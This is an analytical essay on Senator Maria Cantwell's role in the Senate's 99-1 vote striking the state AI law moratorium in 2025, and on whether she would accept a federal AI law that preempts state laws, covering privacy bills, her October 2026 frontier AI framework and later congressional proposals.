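Cantwell's best example was state laws against robocalls, some of them decades old. Her office warned in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* that the compromise would block these laws. Arkansas has since 1981 banned telemarketers from using machines that select and dial numbers and play a recorded message. Louisiana has regulated such machines since 1991 and North Carolina since 2003.

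Suppose Arkansas had taken some of the new money and then sued a telemarketer under its 1981 law. To invoke the pause, the company would have had to show that its dialer was AI or an automated decision system. The amendment kept the bill's definition of an automated decision system, which was broad but covered only processes that produce something like a score or recommendation. A modern dialer that uses past calls to predict who will pick up, and chooses the next number accordingly, fits that definition well. A machine that works down a list of numbers and plays a tape produces no such output, so Cantwell's staff went too far in thinking that any machine that dials without a human would count.

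Arkansas would then have needed the exemption. Cantwell argued that a robocall law is not "generally applicable", because it treats a telemarketer who uses an automatic dialer differently from one who pays people to dial. Arkansas could have replied that the amendment listed laws on unfair or deceptive practices as an example, and that a robocall ban is such a law.

Even if a judge had accepted that reply, the law would still have had to pass the burden test. Arkansas could have argued that the burden was not "undue", since automatic dialers make unwanted calls possible on such a scale. "Disproportionate" would have been harder to answer, because it requires a comparison, and the law puts no burden on people who dial by hand. The amendment said "undue *or* disproportionate", so a law that failed on either ground would have lost its protection.

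Cantwell was therefore right that the test threatened laws people don't usually think of as AI laws. But she overstated the result when she said they "would be preempted", because the pause would have applied only in states that took the money, and only to some dialers.

Her broader warnings about lawsuits were less reliable. She called the amendment "Section 230 on steroids", after the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, and said that states, school districts and parents would have to prove that a law did not overburden tech companies. The amendment did not specify who would bear the burden of proof. It also barred only states and their political subdivisions from enforcing laws, not private parties such as a family suing TikTok, though a company could have argued that a state court would be enforcing the law on the family's behalf. The amendment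 posed a clearer danger to the suit that dozens of state attorneys general had brought against Meta.

The AFL-CIO went further than Cantwell and called the compromise "dangerously worse than the original version" in one respect, because it put even long-standing common law under the burden test. That reading is plausible because the drafters listed common law among the conditional exemptions, which implies that the pause would otherwise cover it.

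### From the evening of June 30 to 4:24 a.m.

Cantwell and Markey filed an amendment on June 30 to remove the whole provision. It was public by 5:17 p.m. in Washington, according to the time stamp on MLex's *US Senators Cantwell, Markey issue amendment to strike state AI law pause* (2025). The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, urged senators to support it and said it would count the vote in its ratings of them. At that point the compromise still looked likely to succeed. Hawley's office would not say whether he still planned to try to remove the moratorium.

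Blackburn left the deal that night. She thanked Cruz but said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She repeated her position from May that federal legislation had to come first, naming the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law. When Axios (2025) asked whether she was negotiating further changes, her spokesperson said she now supported removing the provision.

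Blackburn offered a new amendment, number 2814, "for herself and Ms. Cantwell", rather than simply signing on to the Cantwell-Markey amendment. Its operative text was "Strike section 40012." Markey and the Maine Republican Susan Collins co-sponsored it, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline*. Another page of the Congressional Record (2025) also lists the Alaska Republican Lisa Murkowski and two Democrats, Amy Klobuchar and Andy Kim, as co-sponsors.

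The Senate was by then in a vote-a-rama, the long series of amendment votes near the end of a reconciliation debate. Cruz began speaking at 4:04 a.m. on July 1, according to the log of the Senate Press Gallery (2025). He formally offered the compromise and complained that it "would have passed easily" if "the other side" had not backed out. He blamed "outside interests", including China, California's governor Gavin Newsom and "radical leftwing groups", but did not mention the 17 Republican governors. He then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted.

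Blackburn replied that Congress had "proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology", while the states had passed laws to protect children and entertainers. She asked for a roll call. Voting started at 4:09, and by 4:24 the amendment had passed, 99 to 1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only no vote.

The Senate removed a ten-year moratorium, as Cantwell, Blackburn and most other accounts said, although Communications Daily described the final version as a five-year freeze. The ten-year pause was in section 40012 of the bill. The Blackburn-Cruz amendment would have replaced that section with the five-year version, but the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) confirms that Cruz withdrew the amendment before any vote. Section 40012 therefore still contained the ten-year text when senators voted to strike it.

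### What the count shows

Cruz voted yes, so not all 99 senators who voted for the amendment opposed preemption. Besides the four Republicans the Tribune had named, Collins and Murkowski co-sponsored the amendment, and 46 other Republicans voted for it. If Cruz was right that the compromise would have passed easily, many of those 46 would have voted for a five-year pause a few hours earlier. Blackburn did not rule out preemption in her statement either, provided that Congress passed federal protections first.

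Republicans also had little reason left to vote against removing the moratorium. Cruz, its sponsor, had recommended removing it, and its supporters had no compromise to vote for instead. He had acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". If Blackburn had not requested a roll call, the Senate might have used a voice vote, which would have left no 99-1 tally.

Still, the count shows how little support the ten-year version had once senators had to vote on the record. The measure was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Any senator who believed strongly in it could have voted no, as Tillis did. He had just announced that he would not run again, which he said gave him the "pure freedom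 to call balls and strikes as I see fit", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. He did not speak in the short debate before the vote.

Republican leaders also had a practical reason to drop the provision. The bill passed later that day by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, so losing one supporter over a side issue would have defeated it. But there is no sign that Blackburn threatened to vote against the bill, and she ended her speech by urging colleagues to pass it.

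### Who deserves the credit?

Almost everyone involved claimed some credit for the vote. Cantwell's office described her weeks of warnings. Markey's office published *After Weeks of Markey Raising the Alarm, Senate Strikes AI Moratorium* (2025), and Blackburn's office published *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). A week later, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, Blackburn (2025) referred to "my amendment" and did not mention Cantwell. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, called the result "a monumental win for Republican Governors", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

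The most detailed account from the time, AP's *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*, gives conservatives most of the credit. Republican governors, state lawmakers, think tanks and activists had weakened support for the moratorium over several weeks. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Steve Bannon's podcast to urge viewers to call their senators about what he called "AI amnesty". Davis also told AP that he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral. Only Davis's word supports that claim, and it is somewhat at odds with Cruz's report that Trump liked the compromise.

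The arithmetic supports AP's emphasis. Most Democrats would have voted against the moratorium whoever led them, so the outcome depended on a few Republicans, above all Blackburn. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* reports that the compromise had momentum until she left it, and that Cruz gave up within hours. On the floor, she said the compromise would not have protected governors, state legislators and attorneys general, and she mentioned House members' worries about the language. As a Tennessee Republican, she had her own reasons to take most of these people seriously. Hawley's plan from early June also suggests that the Senate would have faced an amendment to remove the provision even without Cantwell or Markey.

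Cantwell's clearest contribution was the argument about broadband. Axios (2025) reported that Republicans objected to the provision because their states had AI laws they valued and because the pause put popular internet grants at risk. Cantwell had pressed the second point for weeks, and it had already helped force a rewrite through the parliamentarian. She was also ready to act with Blackburn. When Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday night, Cantwell already had a public amendment, Democratic votes and a long list of allies.

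It is harder to tell whether Cantwell's attack on the burden test changed Blackburn's mind. The timing fits, and Blackburn's complaint about the language was close to what Cantwell and the Institute for Law and AI had been saying that day. But children's safety groups, songwriters and conservative activists were making the same complaint, and Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, probably listened to some of them more readily than to Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat. Markey also deserves credit. He had opposed the moratorium on the Senate floor before Cruz published his version, and he filed the first amendment of June 30 with Cantwell. EPIC, a privacy group with no electoral interest in who got credit, thanked Markey, Blackburn, Cantwell and Collins together in *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

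## Would Cantwell accept a federal law that overrides state AI laws?

Cantwell would probably accept such a law if it replaced the state laws with federal rules that she considered strong enough. She offered Republicans that kind of trade on privacy in 2024. She has been less specific about AI. She has attacked "overly broad" preemption and asked for a national law, which leaves room for narrower preemption but doesn't commit her to it.

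Opponents of the moratorium could still disagree about federal law. Some reject preemption outright. Others would let a good federal law replace state laws, and object only to preemption that puts nothing in their place. Still others want a federal floor, a national minimum that states may exceed. On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). Its signatories, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for a floor of binding federal standards for advanced AI, with states keeping the right to add to them.

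A federal law could set minimum standards on most subjects and override state law on a few. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would accept preemption on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI, because these affect national security. It would leave everything else to the states and allow no preemption at all until Congress had put "a truly strong federal framework" into effect.

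### The trade Cantwell offered on privacy

The best evidence of Cantwell's own view is the American Privacy Rights Act. She and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican, released a draft in April 2024, when Cantwell chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and McMorris Rodgers chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Its broad preemption clause would have barred states from keeping or enforcing any law "covered by the provisions" of the act. The draft cited the need for a uniform national standard. The clause would have overridden most provisions of the general privacy laws in California and other states. A long list of exceptions would have preserved states' general consumer protection and civil rights laws, rules on employee and student privacy, data breach notification laws, and contract and tort law. Illinois residents could still have collected the damages set by their state's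 law on biometric data.

In return, people in every state would have gained the right to see, correct and delete their data, and to sue companies over many violations. Companies would have had to limit the data they collected to what they needed. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal law.

The draft would also have regulated some uses of AI, by letting people opt out when a company used an algorithm to make or help make an important decision about them, for example on housing, employment, credit or insurance. So in 2024 Cantwell was willing to give up most of the state profiling rights that her staff defended a year later. Under the 2024 draft, though, consumers would have received a federal right in exchange.

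She had not always been willing to make that trade. Her own 2019 privacy bill overrode only state laws that directly conflicted with it, and stricter state laws did not count as conflicts. In 2022 she refused to support a House privacy bill that would have overridden most state privacy laws, and objected mainly to its weak enforcement. The draft she wrote with McMorris Rodgers gave people a stronger right to sue, which suggests that stronger enforcement was her condition for accepting preemption.

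California's attorney general and a group of attorneys general from other states thought the bill offered too little in return for overriding state laws, and asked Congress to set a minimum standard that states could exceed. A revised House version in June 2024 dropped the sections on civil rights and algorithms. The House committee cancelled its vote that month, and the bill died.

The draft is strong evidence that Cantwell doesn't reject preemption on principle, but weaker evidence of what she would accept on AI. It shows what she was willing to offer in one negotiation, and she might want more in another. States had also been passing general privacy laws since 2018, which gave Congress more working examples to copy than it has for AI.

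### What she has said about AI

Cantwell's AI bills from before the moratorium don't show whether she would accept a federal law that overrides state ones. The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024, which she introduced with Blackburn, the Indiana Republican Todd Young and the Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper, relied on voluntary standards. State laws can hardly conflict with standards that companies have no duty to follow. Another bill with Blackburn, the COPIED Act, would have protected labels showing where content came from and whether AI made it, and let state attorneys general help enforce those protections. Both bills show that she wanted Congress to legislate on AI, but neither included the kind of trade she had offered on privacy.

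After the 99-1 vote, Cantwell said that Congress could not "run over good state consumer protection laws". She added that the result would let senators work together on a federal framework that protected consumers and kept the United States ahead in AI.

Cantwell was a little more specific in December 2025, the day after Trump signed his executive order. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits against states and on conditions on federal money, including broadband grants. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order*, she criticized the order's "overly broad preemption" and said it left consumers "without any protection". She asked Congress to "pass a bipartisan national AI framework".

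The phrase "overly broad" suggests that the problem was this preemption's breadth, along with the lack of federal protection, because someone who opposed all preemption would have little reason to use it. But a supporter of a federal floor could have used the same words, since even a floor overrides state laws that conflict with it. The statement fits the privacy draft well, but it doesn't prove that she would repeat the draft's terms in an AI law.

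### The framework of October 2026

On October 7, 2026, four weeks before the midterm elections, Cantwell published her most detailed plan for a federal AI law. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the plan's six principles. "Frontier" AI means the most advanced models.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency within the Commerce Department, would write enforceable safety standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would cover cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They would also cover self-improving AI and agents that escape from secure testing environments. NIST would update the standards as AI changed and write specialized ones for open-source models. No company could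 release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards.

The government and outside experts would also keep testing models. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a Democratic committee aide said that testing whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon might need national security expertise, while an outside tester might be well placed to check whether agents deceive their operators. Developers would have to disclose risks publicly and report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. Cantwell left the penalties for later negotiation, though the aide said they could be civil or criminal.

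Earlier in the year, Cantwell had co-sponsored S. 3952, a bill by Young that would write NIST's AI standards center into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. The October framework was a considerable change because it would bar developers from releasing models that did not meet the standards. Roll Call connected the change to safety concerns that had grown sharply within a few months, and noted that the White House and some congressional Republicans, by contrast, preferred voluntary standards and self-regulation.

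None of the framework's six principles addresses preemption, and it has no legislative text, so no clause decides which state laws would survive. The aide said the framework could become more than one bill. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only as "a unifying, preemptive statute".

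The framework's structure suggests a possible compromise. If Congress turned only the NIST standards into law, it could override state safety rules for frontier models and leave alone the laws on deepfakes, rents and robocalls that Cantwell defended in 2025. The catastrophic risks in the framework are close to those on which ARI would accept federal control. Ben Rossen of OpenAI had also seen frontier-model safety as the area where separate state rules posed the greatest danger.

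However, the framework also calls for protections for children, support for workers and human oversight of "consequential" AI, all of which states already regulate. If Congress wrote detailed federal rules on these subjects, companies would ask for preemption there too. Cantwell would then have to decide whether to repeat the privacy trade or insist on a federal minimum that states could exceed.

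### The proposals since July 2025

Republicans kept pressing for preemption after the Senate vote. At a hearing in September 2025, Cruz raised it with White House adviser Michael Kratsios, who repeated the argument that differing state laws favor large companies. Cruz did not say what a federal standard would contain, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). That November, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump urged them on, arguing for one federal standard instead of 50 state ones. They gave up in early December, and the executive order followed about a week later.

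Supporters of these efforts were vague about the federal protections that would replace state laws, a weakness Cantwell had also identified in the moratorium.

In 2026 the proposals started to include more of those protections. On March 20 the White House published recommendations for a federal AI law, arguing that fragmented state laws threatened innovation, competitiveness and a coherent national policy. Blackburn, Cantwell's partner from the previous summer, was now writing a federal law herself. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) described her discussion draft as the clearest example of how to turn the recommendations into a statute.

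In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programs into law, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, who had analyzed the moratorium's broadband clauses, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged that its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good as written.

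By that account, the draft met half of Cantwell's test because it offered federal rules, but it overrode many more state laws than those rules replaced. A three-year limit would have reduced the harm without correcting that mismatch.

On July 23, Obernolte proposed a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its co-sponsors included Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. It would set national requirements for audits, incident reports, transparency and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. The sponsors said uniform rules would avoid a patchwork of state regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would override new state laws on third-party audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. It would generally let states regulate how people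 deploy and use AI, according to FAI's favorable analysis, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

Of these proposals, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to what Cantwell's record suggests she could accept. It preempts state laws on roughly the subjects it regulates, and its audits and incident reports resemble those in her framework. She would presumably ask whether an audit under the bill could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, as it could under her own plan. Her complaints about the 2022 privacy bill suggest that she would also examine the penalties closely.

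The National Governors Association supports a similar division of work. *'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November that the association wants federal rules for national risks while states protect consumers, workers and children.

Majority Leader Thune led Senate Republicans' work on their own bill in the fall, and Cantwell was not involved in the negotiations. Cruz said a federal standard would have to "address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws", but he also wanted "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety, according to Roll Call. That moved him somewhat closer to Cantwell on outside testing. Her absence from the talks is weak evidence of her view on preemption, because Thune's party held the majority and he could choose his negotiators.

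### If she becomes chair again

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Cantwell is likely to chair the Commerce Committee again because seniority favors her, but she does not take over automatically. The majority party chooses chairs through seniority, party rules and internal votes, and has traditionally given seniority the most weight, according to *Democrats Flip the Senate*, an alert from the law firm Jenner & Block.

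As chair, Cantwell could schedule the hearings and markups that she had to request in 2025. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expected the committee's priorities to include AI governance, children's online safety and a federal privacy law. A privacy law would again raise the question of whether federal law should override state laws, which she and McMorris Rodgers faced in 2024.

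Cantwell could not pass an AI law with Democratic votes alone. Hickenlooper estimated that his party could hold as many as 56 seats, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and Trump could veto the bill. Republicans would have good reason to ask for preemption in return for their support. She would then have to say how much she would concede, which she could avoid while opposing other people's proposals.

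A new committee on AI could weaken her control of that negotiation. In September, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee, arguing that Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep up with the technology (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper took up the idea on November 19 in a letter to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for majority leader (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

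Hickenlooper wrote that a select committee could "complement" existing committees and should have "power and resources", but he did not specify what power, which the resolution creating the committee would have to define. If the select committee could only investigate and hold hearings, Cantwell's committee would still write the main AI bill, but would have to share public attention and expert witnesses. If the Senate let the select committee approve legislation, she might have to share or give up some of the drafting. Luján and Hickenlooper both served under her on the Commerce Committee, so neither proposal came from a rival committee trying to take its work.

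Van Hollen's reply was more favorable to existing committee chairs. He proposed a bipartisan joint committee with the House but also promised to strengthen current committees' oversight of AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Joint committees usually study problems and leave legislation to the regular committees, so under his plan Cantwell would probably keep the main role in drafting a federal AI law and its preemption clause.
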